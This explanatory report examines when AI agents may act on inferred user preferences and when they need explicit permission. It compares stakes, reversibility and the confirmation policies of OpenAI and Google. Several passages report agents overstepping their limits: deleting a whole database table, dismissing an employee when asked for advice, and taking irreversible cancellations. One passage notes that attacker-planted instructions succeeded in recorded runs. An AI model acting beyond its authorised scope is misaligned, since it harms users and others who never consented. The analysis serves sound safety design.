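# When an AI agent may act on what it infers a user wants, and when it must ask first

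## Guessing what a user wants and having permission to do it

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal on a user's behalf by taking actions, whereas a chatbot only writes replies. The user states the goal in ordinary language, an AI model plans the steps, and the agent carries them out with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of AI capabilities and risks, adds that agents keep important details in memory and work with much less human oversight or help. The agent therefore makes many small choices itself, and the user has usually given no instruction about most of them. Whoever sets limits for an agent has to decide when it may act on what it believes the user wants and when it must ask permission first.

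Companies now sell such agents to the general public. OpenAI launched its version, "dots", on 29 September 2026. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements and budgeting among their tasks. By early December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* was describing them as assistants that learn what matters to a user and find ways to help before the user asks. In one of its examples, a dot notices that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less. It checks the store's price-match policy without asking, but starts a refund request only after the user approves.

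Other products set similar limits. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) describes Muse, an agent that pursues a user's ongoing goals through connected applications and a browser, but asks permission before sending a message or making a purchase. Another agent, Cue, is supposed to have its own email, phone, computer and wallet, within boundaries the user sets.

### Where the guesses come from

An *inferred preference* is what an agent concludes a user wants from past behaviour or context, without the user having told it. *Beyond expert users* (2026) gave agents a tool for querying a user's past purchases and ratings. An agent could, for example, list everything the user rated four or higher, or average the ratings by genre. The results describe what the user bought and how they rated it, and the agent infers from them that the user would like another item of the same sort. *BehaviorMem* (2026), which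 builds a memory of shoppers from what they do on e-commerce sites, treats remembering what people did and inferring what their choices imply about them as abilities that need separate tests.

Messages and files are another source of information about what a user wants. Axios reported in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) that ChatGPT's default model draws on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user has connected it, Gmail. The selling point is that users have to repeat themselves less often.

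An agent can also infer what a user wants from stored memory, which it carries from one conversation to the next. The first version in ChatGPT, from 2024, mostly saved a note when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Since 2025 a background process has built a memory from past conversations without being asked, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* presents a more capable version of that process. In its demonstration, a user asks for help with a few free days in Singapore. The assistant steers the plan towards wildlife and photography, insists on strong air conditioning, and favours restaurants that take reservations, because past chats suggest that this user dislikes cramped seating when dining alone.

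Some of the preferences in the memory were stated by the user. OpenAI lists these ("I'm vegetarian") alongside implicit ones, such as inferring from "I live near San Francisco" that the user will want local suggestions. But acting on a stated preference usually takes some guessing too. A user who says only that they're vegetarian hasn't told the agent which of six vegetarian dishes to buy.

Evidence of what a user wants is also messier than a list of preferences. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of personalised agents, scatters signs of a user's preferences through a long history of interactions instead of listing them. The agent has to tell consistent preferences from actions that meant nothing, and allow for preferences that change. For example, a user in such a test might avoid spicy food because of a stomach condition, and the agent would have to work that out from their orders.

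### What a question costs

Even if inferred preferences are only guesses, an agent that checked every one with its user would lose most of its usefulness. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of test scenarios about when agents should check with their users, says that asking about everything "defeats the purpose of having an agent".

An agent also has to wait for answers to its questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who runs several agents at once, each with its own task. The person is available only now and then, so each question stays pending until they get to it. While it waits, an agent can do work that does not depend on the answer, such as extracting suppliers' prices, and can keep searching existing records for the answer. It cannot finish the task until the person replies or it finds the answer in the records. People also have limited attention. The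 software practitioners interviewed and surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched their agents more or less closely depending partly on how much time they had and how tired they were.

In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of systems that offer help unprompted, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) weigh the disruption of interrupting a user against the harm of misunderstanding them, exceeding what they allowed or exposing private information. They say an agent can stay silent, ask, assist or act, where assisting means offering something the user is free to reject, such as a suggestion or a draft. For example, an agent assists when it fills a shopping basket without ordering, and acts when it places the order.

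### Missing a fact and missing permission

An agent may stop to ask because it lacks a fact or because it lacks permission. In Pochampally's examples, an agent needs a fact when it asks which of two files named "final_report.pdf" the user means, and needs permission when it asks whether it may permanently delete a file. It can need permission even when it already has every fact.

An agent can often look up a missing fact instead of asking the user. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the request "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", which assumes that exactly one reservation fits the name. If the search displays one reservation but reports a total of two, the agent can open the second or ask which one the user meant, but it should not simply cancel the one displayed. The paper's rule is to look when a read-only search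 can settle the matter and ask the user when it can't.

Zhao and colleagues tested 36 earlier models on tasks that involved searching for records and allowed an irreversible action. The models took that action in 80% of runs when only one record existed, in 54% when the search results included a second record in the count but didn't show it, and in 20% when the results listed both. The newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second record when it was counted but not shown, and then never acted. However, they acted in more than 90% of runs when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another. Better models do not fix this failure, because an agent that sees the same results whether or not a second record exists cannot behave differently in the two cases until it asks someone.

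Looking things up helps much less with permission, because a search can find a record of permission the user has already given but can't create permission. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a design for customer-service agents, collects information and permission separately. If a customer wants to cancel something and the agent needs a reason for the form, the system uses the customer's answer only to fill in the reason. A person might well give a reason while still deciding. The system then shows the exact action, with any consequences that need approval, and waits for a separate yes.

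*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) similarly sorts the reasons for an agent to pause and gives a remedy for each. If a user says "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah or how much, the agent lacks an input, and it should name the missing details and ask only for those. If it cannot confirm the current state, perhaps because a web page failed to show whether a payment went through, it should run one limited check and hand the matter to a person if the check fails. If the next step makes a binding commitment or a high-impact change that the user has not clearly approved, there is an authority gap, and the agent should state the consequences and request approval.

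An agent can lack both knowledge of what the user wants and permission to act. Zhao and colleagues cite the American Law Institute's 1958 account of agency law, the law on people who act for others. Under that account, a human agent who ought to see that an instruction has conflicting readings ordinarily has no authority to act on it until someone clarifies which reading is meant.

### What counts as permission

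*Authorisation* is permission the user has actually given for an action, either in advance or at the moment. In a *confirmation*, the agent asks the user immediately before a specific action and waits for the answer. In advance, a user can set a *standing rule*, an instruction that the agent may take a kind of action, must ask first, or must never take it ("never email my employer"). A *mandate* is a more formal, recorded grant of authority that others can check, with limits such as the amount, the seller and an expiry date.

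A user who gives an instruction also authorises some actions they don't spell out. Somebody who asks an agent to book a particular flight has presumably allowed it to type their name into the airline's form. The *scope* of an instruction is the set of actions it covers, whether stated or fairly implied, and *overreach* is any action the agent takes outside that scope. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite two examples from a catalogue of failures compiled by Microsoft's AI Red Team, which probes systems for weaknesses. In one, a user tells an agent to "get rid of" a record and it deletes the entire database table. In the other, a user asks a personnel agent for advice on managing an underperforming employee, and it dismisses the employee.

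What an agent has access to differs from what the user has asked it to do, though software often treats the two as the same. A user who connects an email account makes it technically possible for the agent to send any message to anyone, but has not asked it to send any particular message. *Let the Agent Do It?* concludes from its interviews and survey that a permission system should treat the agent's technical powers and the user's request separately, and should keep its boundaries when the agent changes its plan.

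### Four cases

The cases below are invented. In each one, the agent has the facts it needs to carry out the action, but the user has given no explicit instruction about it.

1. **The coffee.** The user has bought the same $18 of coffee every month for a year. The agent could place this month's order. If the user turns out not to want it, putting the mistake right costs $5.
2. **The passport number.** The user has booked a hotel. The agent could send the hotel the user's passport number.
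3. **The car insurance.** The agent has found a policy that costs $240 a year less than the user's present one and has a higher excess, the part of a claim that the user pays before the insurer pays anything (Americans call it a deductible). The agent could switch.
4. **The free trial.** The agent could sign the user up for a service. To do so it must accept terms under which the trial becomes a $15 monthly charge, and which require arbitration, meaning that a private arbitrator and not a court decides any dispute.

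The coffee is the only case where the user has already done what the agent proposes to do, about a dozen times. In the others, the agent has to reason from one thing to another: from a booking to releasing a document number, from a preference for lower prices to a policy that makes the user pay more of each claim, and from an interest in a service to a contract with the company that provides it.

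Each case can also produce both sorts of question. With the insurance, the agent might ask how large an excess the user could afford, which is a request for a fact, or whether to switch the policy, which is a request for permission. A user who answers "$500" to the first question has not agreed to the switch.

The harm from a wrong guess depends on the *stakes*, meaning how much would be lost, and by whom, if the user didn't want the action. It also depends on *reversibility*, meaning whether the action can be undone, what undoing it would take, and how long that remains possible.

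### Two answers

A good guess about what a user wants is not the same as the user's permission, but that doesn't settle whether an agent always needs permission. There are two answers to test.

The first answer is that the required confidence rises with the stakes. Each action has a *threshold*, the confidence in an inferred preference above which acting is better than asking, and a short formula calculates it from how bad each possible mistake would be. The coffee might need only a decent guess and the insurance a very good one, but an agent that is sure enough may do either. Tang and colleagues trace this kind of weighing to older research on mixed-initiative interaction, where people and software pass control back and forth. That research weighs the expected benefit of stepping in against the user's state of attention and the disruption an interruption would cause. The answer depends heavily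 on *calibration*, the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often its guess is right. An agent that reports 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time will act in some cases where it should ask.

The second answer is that some actions need authorisation however confident the agent is about what the user wants. Tang and colleagues adopt a version of this in a model that separates the agent's beliefs about the user from a ledger of permissions, which records what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when. New evidence about the user's tastes changes only the beliefs. The ledger changes only with a verified act of consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal, so the agent cannot treat the user's likely agreement as permission. Anyone who takes this approach still has to say which actions need their own entry and which a general instruction already covers.

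The two answers often give the same result. Both can allow the coffee order, and both stop an agent that has real doubts about the insurance. They differ when the action is serious and the agent is almost certain, with good reason, that the user would say yes. The first answer allows the agent to go ahead, while the second still requires it to wait for the user if the action needs authorisation.

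## Rating what an action puts at stake

Both answers require a way to rate the stakes. Raising a threshold with the stakes requires measuring them first, and a list of actions that always need authorisation must be based on what those actions can do to people.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how the company rated the actions of Operator, an early agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. The company sorted actions by how badly they could harm the user or anyone else, and by how easily someone could reverse the result. Before adding safeguards, it also tested the model on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which a user could have reversed within a few minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong item in a food order, and a medication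 reminder with the wrong date. The reminder could have done the most harm, although only the food order involved money.

### Five dimensions

The *size of the loss* is how much worse off someone would be if the action turned out to be unwanted. It can differ a lot from the action's price. With the coffee, only $5 is at stake, the cost of correcting a mistaken order. Switching the insurance saves money, but after an accident the user could owe more in extra excess than the switch saves in a year. Some losses, such as a missed dose of medicine, have no price, and whoever sets the limits has to judge how they compare with money.

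*Reversibility* is harder to rate, because an undo button is only weak evidence that an action's effects can be reversed. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the effects of agents' tools into five classes and suggests a default for each. The examples here are invented.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing has changed | Searching for flights | Act |
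| Restorable | Someone can put the earlier state back exactly | Renaming a private file | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Buying something the seller takes back for a fee | Ask, or act within a budget the user has approved |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can open an account | Ask each time |
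| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending a private document to a stranger | Never act without the user's explicit authorisation |

An action is restorable only if somebody has a full record of the earlier state, the agent can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Disclosure always fails the last condition. For example, a user can delete a public post, but the people who read it still know what it said.

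Undoing a mistake can also cause a new one. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else edit it afterwards, and then restored the copy saved before either edit. This erased the other person's work along with the agent's. A more careful method, which merged the changes, removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits touched the same line, the method left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

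Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. In one of Pochampally's examples, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. The agent can move a thumbnail image to the Trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, or delete it permanently. A user who checks the folder once a year is unlikely to notice a mistake within 30 days, so a rating should account for whether the user is likely to notice in time.

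An agent that must ask before every irreversible action may not have to ask often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that Anthropic found most agent actions to be low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction, such as messages to outsiders, to be irreversible. But most of the use Anthropic studied was software engineering. An agent that runs someone's household probably sends messages and buys things much more often than a coding agent does.

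The *effect on other people* needs its own rating because the agent's evidence is about the user. If an agent cancels a dinner reservation for six, five guests lose their evening plans, even though the user may lose nothing. The agent can learn what the user likes by watching them for a year, but not what the guests would accept. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the severity of agents' actions, therefore checks whether an effect stays within the user's own belongings or reaches another person, an outside address or something shared.

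AI models may not be this cautious on their own. Pochampally wrote 12 pairs of scenarios that differed in whether other people would see the result. Visibility barely changed how often the ten models chose to act. The largest average fall was 16.7 percentage points, and one model acted slightly more often when others would see the result. The pairs covered only three kinds of situation, so the finding may not hold in others, but it is a reason to include visibility in the rules.

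The *length of the commitment* matters because a loss can keep growing unnoticed. A $15 monthly charge costs $180 if the user notices it after a year. Sharing a folder with an accountant, unlike emailing one file, also discloses whatever the user adds to the folder later. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* covers this kind of commitment with a question about whether an action gives someone standing access.

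The last dimension is the *sensitivity of the data*. The sensitive categories in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) are health, financial and location data, personal communications, and credentials or identity. Yan rates sensitivity separately from the type of action because an agent can handle private information without changing anything, as when it reads a bank record.

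These ratings should not be averaged. Sending the passport number costs no money and signs the user up for nothing, so its average would look mild, even though nobody can take the number back. Waghmare and Sufi classify an action by its most serious effect. Similarly, *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people supervise agents, requires approval for any action that could be hard to undo or could affect safety, security, privacy, important data or other people. But such checks treat a $5 problem and a $5,000 problem alike unless they also measure the size of the problem.

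### Why alarming words are a poor guide

Frightening words are a poor guide to what an action puts at stake. Pochampally used small grids of scenarios to test how far words and consequences each affect models' decisions. One grid combines the phrases "permanently delete" and "remove" with two targets: a cache file, which is a temporary copy that a program can make again, and a file named "thesis_final.docx". Permanently deleting the cache file loses nothing that matters, but removing the thesis could lose years of work. A filter that stops the agent at "permanently delete" would interrupt the user over the cache file and let the agent remove the thesis without asking.

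Across six such grids, the real consequences affected how often the models acted at least as much as the wording did. The difference was largest for code changes, where consequences shifted the average rate of action by 94 percentage points and wording shifted it by 6. For files, the shifts were 28 and 2 points. Both shifts were 10 points for purchases and 1 point for emails, so in those two areas the models hardly distinguished serious actions from trivial ones that sounded serious.

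An agent also becomes less useful when it pays too much attention to how risky a task looks. *AgentBoundary* (2026) varied how risky a task looked separately from whether the agent had permission to do it. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, behaved safely in 99.5% of the tasks that looked routine but led to something forbidden. It completed only 28.7% of the tasks that looked risky but were permitted.

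The user's own words can mislead too. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that takes "clean up my desktop" to mean deleting every file on it (OpenAI, 2025). The instruction sounds harmless, and most ways of following it are. The agent therefore has to rate the specific step it is about to take, including which files it will affect, and notice when that step depends on an assumption about what the user meant.

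### Small actions that add up

An agent that rates each action separately can miss what several actions put at stake together. Suppose an agent may place any order under $20 without asking. Fifty orders of $19 come to $950, and none of them breaks the rule. Similarly, if a user has three copies of a photograph, deleting the first two loses nothing, but deleting the third loses the photograph. The agent should therefore keep a running record of its actions and rate each new one by what it adds to those already taken.

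Actions of different kinds can also be riskier together than alone. Reading a private file sends nothing to anyone, and opening a web page usually looks harmless, but an agent that reads the file and then opens a web address containing part of its text has sent that part to whoever runs the site. To account for this, Waghmare and Sufi built a rule that treats every action that could send data out as irreversible once an agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list.

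They applied the rule to recorded runs of an older Claude model. In 29 of the runs, an attacker's planted instructions had succeeded and the harmful action could be identified. A simpler rule, which asks before anything that changes or sends data, would have paused the agent at that action in 18 runs. The rule with a memory would have paused it in all 29, and it added only nine questions across 1,209 ordinary runs. It caught the other 11 only because it treated web visits as a possible leak. The recordings can't show whether a user would have answered the extra questions correctly.

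*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* gives its highest grade only when an agent completes at least two consequential actions of rising severity, such as copying data to an outsider and then deleting the original.

### OpenAI's three levels

Companies have turned considerations like these into lists that developers can apply quickly. One is in OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate software by clicking and typing on screen, as a person would. As of June 2026, the list had three levels.

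At the strictest level, the agent hands over and the user performs the step. This covers two things:

- the final step of changing a password;
- getting past a safety barrier in the browser or on a website, such as a warning about an insecure connection, or a paywall.

At the middle level, the agent may perform the step but must ask immediately beforehand. It applies to:

- deleting data, whether on the computer or in cloud storage;
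- changing account permissions, sharing settings or lasting access, such as the keys that let one program use another;
- solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep automated visitors out;
- installing or running newly downloaded software, scripts, browser extensions or code for the browser's console;
- sending, posting or submitting something, or representing the user to others in any other way;
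- subscribing to notifications or unsubscribing from them;
- confirming financial transactions;
- changing system settings, such as a private network connection, security options or the computer's password;
- taking actions that concern medical care.

At the third level, the user's first request can be enough, provided that it explicitly allows the step. If it doesn't, or if it's unclear, the agent asks right before acting. The steps are:

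- logging in to a site that the user asked to visit;
- accepting the browser's permission prompts;
- passing an age check;
- accepting "are you sure?" warnings from third parties;
- uploading files;
- moving or renaming files;
- entering code that the model wrote into tools or an operating system;
- sending sensitive data, if the user explicitly approved that particular use of it.

A user who writes "log in to my electricity account and find last month's bill" has given the agent permission to log in. If the agent then finds that the bill is overdue, it must ask before paying.

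The guide's levels don't strictly follow the size of the possible loss. The agent must ask every time before unsubscribing from a newsletter, which is easy to reverse, but an earlier instruction is enough for it to upload a file, even though that can disclose the file for good. One explanation is that the levels depend on both how much harm a step could do and how fully a user can describe it in advance. Someone who asks an agent to upload a particular file to a particular site has already described nearly everything about the upload, while someone who asks for running shoes has left open the price, the seller and the delivery charge, which the agent learns only at the checkout.

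The guide requires confirmation for every purchase, whether it costs $4 or $4,000, even if it's a coffee the user has bought a dozen times. OpenAI also tells developers, more broadly, to keep a person involved in purchases, work inside logged-in accounts, destructive actions and anything hard to reverse. That instruction covers serious actions that the lists leave out.

### Google's categories

Google publishes a similar guide for agents built on its Gemini models. When the model proposes an action, a safety system can classify it as allowed, as needing confirmation, or as blocked. The developer's software carries out an allowed action, asks the user about one that needs confirmation, and stops or handles a blocked one some other way. Google Cloud's version of the guide, *Computer Use model and tool*, describes only the first two outcomes. It adds that the terms of service forbid developers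 from bypassing a request for confirmation.

Newer Gemini models have seven built-in categories for deciding when the user must confirm:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Financial transactions | Payments, retail checkout and regulated goods |
| Sensitive data modification | Unauthorised changes to health, financial or government records |
| Communication | Sending emails, chat messages or drafts |
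| Account creation | Registering new accounts on websites |
| Data modification | Changing files, sharing data and deleting stored data |
| User consent management | Cookie banners and privacy prompts, which the user must deal with |
| Legal terms and agreements | Terms of service and binding contracts |

Google also offers developers a sample instruction to give to the model, and its list is longer. The agent must stop for purchases, transfers, gambling, emails, posts and legal agreements. It must also stop before:

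- logging in to any account;
- solving a CAPTCHA;
- opening, downloading or saving files from the web;
- sharing files or data with anyone, or moving the user's data between systems;
- opening or changing health, financial or government records, or revealing identifiers such as a bank account number;
- using the browsing history, bookmarks, autofill data or saved passwords;
- impersonating or misrepresenting anyone.

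If the agent gets stuck, it should ask the user to take over. It should carry out any other step without asking.

### What the differences assume

The two companies differ on who can relax a rule in advance. OpenAI lets the user do it by explicitly allowing certain steps in the first request, which assumes users can foresee those steps and will mention them. Google lets the developer switch off some built-in categories, and its example is switching off the data-modification category for an agent that archives old log files. Google's approach assumes the developer knows what the agent's users need, which is plausible for a log archiver but much less so for a general assistant. Even with a category switched off, the model may still ask for confirmation.

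OpenAI treats an explicit request as enough permission to log in, as if logging in were just a way of reaching the page. Google's sample instruction requires confirmation for every login. The stricter rule makes sense if the login itself creates the danger, because an agent inside an account can reach everything the account holds. It also means the agent asks more questions, many of them about sites the user has just told it to open.

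OpenAI's lists leave out legal terms. A developer could count accepting a contract as "representing the user to a third party", but could also mistake a tick-box for a routine prompt that an earlier approval covers. Google gives legal terms their own category, and its sample instruction forbids the agent to accept them on the user's behalf. Google thus treats agreeing to terms as a serious act, even when it is free and takes one click.

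CAPTCHAs raise the question of whose permission counts. Under OpenAI's guide, the agent may solve one if the user says yes at that moment. Google's sample instruction forbids the agent to solve them, which fits the view that the website's owner wants a human there and the user can't override that. But the same instruction tells the agent to ask the user to confirm before going ahead, and it's unclear whether a yes lifts the ban. In Google Cloud's example, the model asks the user to complete the puzzle.

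The lists also differ in how they treat actions that nobody thought to include. Under Google's sample instruction, the agent goes ahead, which is safe only if the list is complete. OpenAI's instruction covers anything hard to reverse, which gives the developer a reason to stop. But someone still has to decide what counts as hard to reverse, which is difficult even for people who study it. When Sufi, working with suggestions from an AI system, reviewed the project's draft recovery ratings for 148 tools, only 75 of the reviewed ratings matched the drafts, and most of the others were stricter. The differences were partly over whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could reverse it.

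### From the name of a tool to its consequences

A list that mentions "deleting data" helps only if the software can identify which actions delete data. Agents act by calling tools, and the user may not understand a tool's technical name. Many services now offer their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that lets an agent discover new tools while it works, so people can't write rules for every tool in advance.

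Yan built a classifier to close this gap. It sorts tools by consequences that a layperson understands, so that one standing rule, such as "never delete anything", can apply to every service. It labels each tool by what it can do, for example read, create, change, delete, send, spend or control something physical. It also labels the kind of sensitive data the tool handles, and whether the tool affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world. Yan adapted some of these ideas from *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), in which experts worked out the possible effects of actions in mobile apps. The language models tested there had trouble with the subtler effects.

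When an agent connects to a service, Yan's software receives each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, assigns the labels, and the software stores them. Each time the agent calls the tool, the software looks up the labels and applies the user's standing rule, or the strictest rule if several apply.

To test the labels, Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers and had three people independently label 120 of them. The selection deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so it was probably harder to classify than a more ordinary set. Yan used 20 to improve the classifier's instructions and tested it on the other 100. The classifier gave exactly the same set of action labels as the people on 69% of those, and got the main action right on 90%, even if it missed or added a secondary one. It matched people's labels for data sensitivity on 77.8%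 and for effects beyond the user on 86.9%.

The keyword matching results are more evidence against judging by words. Keyword matching produced the exact set of labels for 43.3% of the 120 tools, compared with 72.5% for the language model.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The classifier let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped, and it stopped 4% of those it should have left alone. A 14% failure rate is high for a user who has said "never". Sending low-confidence cases to the user cut that rate to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The improvement was small because the classifier was usually confident when it was wrong, and only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence cut-off. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

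Even a perfect version would rate only the tool, not the particular call. It assigns labels when the agent discovers the tool and never inspects the details that the agent later fills in. This is efficient, since one set of labels serves every later use, but a tool that deletes files gets the same label whether the agent uses it to delete a cache file or a thesis.

Waghmare and Sufi rate each call instead. They start from the worst the tool can do and lower the rating only when the call's details match a narrow form they have listed as safer. But those details don't always determine what is at stake. Closing a browser tab is the same command every time, but when Waghmare and Sufi closed tabs that held unsaved text, whether the text came back depended on the browser and how the page stored it.

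Developers also can't just rely on the hints that many tool makers provide, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi compared these hints with their own draft ratings for 481 tools, and the two differed on 118. For 61 of those, the agent would stop and ask under one but not the other.

### The four cases

The ratings below are judgements, and some depend on details the agent would have to check, such as what the new insurance policy excludes. The last two rows show how OpenAI's levels and Google's sample instruction treat each action. Both require confirmation for the coffee as well as the insurance, although the coffee rates low on four of the five dimensions and at most medium on the fifth.

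| | Coffee | Passport number | Car insurance | Free trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of loss | Low: $5 | Uncertain: usually nothing, but serious if someone misuses the number | High: extra excess on every claim, and more if the policy covers less | Medium: $180 a year if the user doesn't notice, plus a weaker position in a dispute |
| Reversibility | Medium: the user can put it right at a known cost | Low: nobody can make the recipient unsee it | Medium before an accident, low after one | Medium: cancelling stops the charge but may not undo the arbitration clause |
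| Effect on other people | Low | Low: the harm falls mainly on the user | Medium: it may affect anyone else who drives the car | Low |
| Length of commitment | Low: one order | High: as long as the hotel keeps the number | High: the length of the policy | High: until the user cancels |
| Sensitivity of data | Low: the seller already has the details | High: a government identifier | Medium: personal and driving details | Medium: contact and card details |
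| OpenAI | Confirm when buying | Earlier approval is enough if it covered this use of the number; otherwise confirm | Confirm when switching | Confirm when submitting the form; legal terms not named |
| Google | Confirm | Confirm | Confirm, including the contract | Confirm, including the terms |

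## How much past behaviour shows about what a user wants

Whether an agent should act on a guess about what a user wants depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. The agent estimates that likelihood mostly from the user's past behaviour. Even a dozen coffee orders are weaker evidence of what the user wants than they seem, because people often repeat things for reasons other than wanting them.

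### How behaviour misleads

Habit is one such reason. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses data from a large payment card network to study what happens when a bank replaces a customer's card. The old card stops working, so the customer has to actively renew each subscription. In an earlier version of the study, which covered ten popular services, cancellations rose from 2% in a typical month to at least 8% in months when a card was replaced (reported in Harford, 2023, *Netflix and bill*). Some of those customers may have wanted to avoid typing in new card details. Others had probably been paying for something they no longer valued, and an agent that looked only at their payments would have taken them for loyal customers. *Selling Subscriptions* estimates that obstacles to cancelling, including inattention, roughly double sellers' revenues on average.

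People's choices also depend on the options they have. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) contrasts the preferences *revealed* by such choices with *considered* preferences, the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Someone who buys the same coffee every month may never have come across a better one. Lack of self-control can mislead an agent even when the user knows the alternatives. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models people whose choices in the moment contradict what they actually want, and shows that a platform can sometimes raise their engagement while making them less happy. An agent that learns from a user's late-night takeaway orders may be learning a habit the user wants to break.

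The past behaviour recorded on a user's account may be someone else's. A US court found that Amazon had broken the law by charging parents, without their consent, for virtual items, such as a "boatload of doughnuts", that children had bought in apps. The FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, later announced that customers could claim more than $70 million in refunds. An agent working from the purchase history would have concluded that the parent wanted more of these items.

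Preferences change too, and AI models are slow to adapt. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user's earlier preference was settled, in doubt or replaced. In their example, a user who prefers savoury food starts exploring bakeries and later says she now enjoys something sweet. People who read such conversations favoured a reply that acted on the old preference 90% of the time when it was settled, but only 8.5% of the time when it was in doubt. The eight models in the study, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, still relied mainly on the old preference in 59% of replies when it was in doubt and 52% after the user replaced it. The same models usually recognised a suitable reply in a list, even though they often failed to write one themselves.

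Silence is especially easy to misread. A user who has never objected to a hotel receiving their passport number may not have known that it did. If an agent orders the coffee without asking and hears no complaint, the silence is evidence of approval only if the user noticed the order and could easily have refused it. The agent's orders also enter the purchase history, where they can be mistaken for the user's choices. An agent should therefore record who made each purchase, and count a guess as correct only if the user had a real chance to say no.

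### Choices compared with instructions

An alternative to relying on past behaviour is to have users describe what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two approaches with 267 people in the United States. Each person made 13 choices between two lotteries, which are gambles with known prizes and odds. One choice might be between a sure $10 and an even chance of $25. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and could look back at their own choices while writing. They had a reason to write good instructions, because their bonus could depend on a lottery that an agent picked. They then made 13 new choices. One agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, tried to predict these from the person's first 13 choices, and another tried to predict them from the instructions.

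| What the agent had to go on | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's first 13 choices | 74% |

People's choices showed slightly more about their preferences than their instructions did, and two of the more informative choices were enough to match the instructions. This is probably because people found their preferences hard to put into words, as the instructions Claude wrote did about as well as the choices.

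The averages hide large differences between people. The choices gave better predictions for 46% of people, the instructions for 28%, and the two did equally well for 27% (the figures are rounded). People were also poor judges of which would work better for them. When one agent was more accurate, 56% chose to rely on it, which is not significantly better than chance.

An agent could use both a user's past choices and their instructions, but the two sometimes conflict. When given both and they led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Whoever sets an agent's limits should therefore decide which source takes priority, or it will depend on the model.

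Even with 13 choices to learn from and favourable conditions, the agent was wrong about a quarter of the time. The new lotteries resembled the old ones, every question had two options, and people could see every prize and probability. The experiment took 27 minutes on average, so nobody's circumstances had time to change.

It is much harder to infer what a user wants when contracts or personal data are involved. An insurance policy has exclusions that the user may never have read, and its main consequences come only after an accident. Choices between lotteries might show how much risk someone tolerates, but they can't show whether that person could find $1,000 after a crash. The effects of sharing personal data depend heavily on who receives it and what they do with it, and a lottery has nothing comparable. Ellis and Huang also point out that what people say and what they choose may differ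 when they give in to short-term temptation or want to look good. It may then be unclear which reflects their true preference.

### Predicting one person or the average person

The agent given no information about the person still got 65% of the lottery choices right. Most of the accuracy in the experiment therefore came from knowing what people generally choose. Research on *digital twins*, AI models meant to answer questions as one particular person would, has found a similar result.

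In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used a model to build "digital twins" of people from their answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 new studies, and each twin was scored on how close its answers came to the person's. For example, on a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 scored 83%. The twins averaged 74.8%. The same model averaged 74.6% with only 14 demographic facts, such as age, education and political party, and 73.4% with no information about the person. Random answers averaged 62.9%. A score of about 75% therefore shows little knowledge of the individual, since the hundreds of personal answers added only 1.4 points to what the model scored without any information.

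Correlation is a better test of whether a model can tell people apart. It is 1 if the twins' answers rise and fall exactly with the people's, and 0 if the two are unrelated. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.20 for the full twins and 0.15 for those based on demographics alone. Changing the underlying model, including to the newer Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help much.

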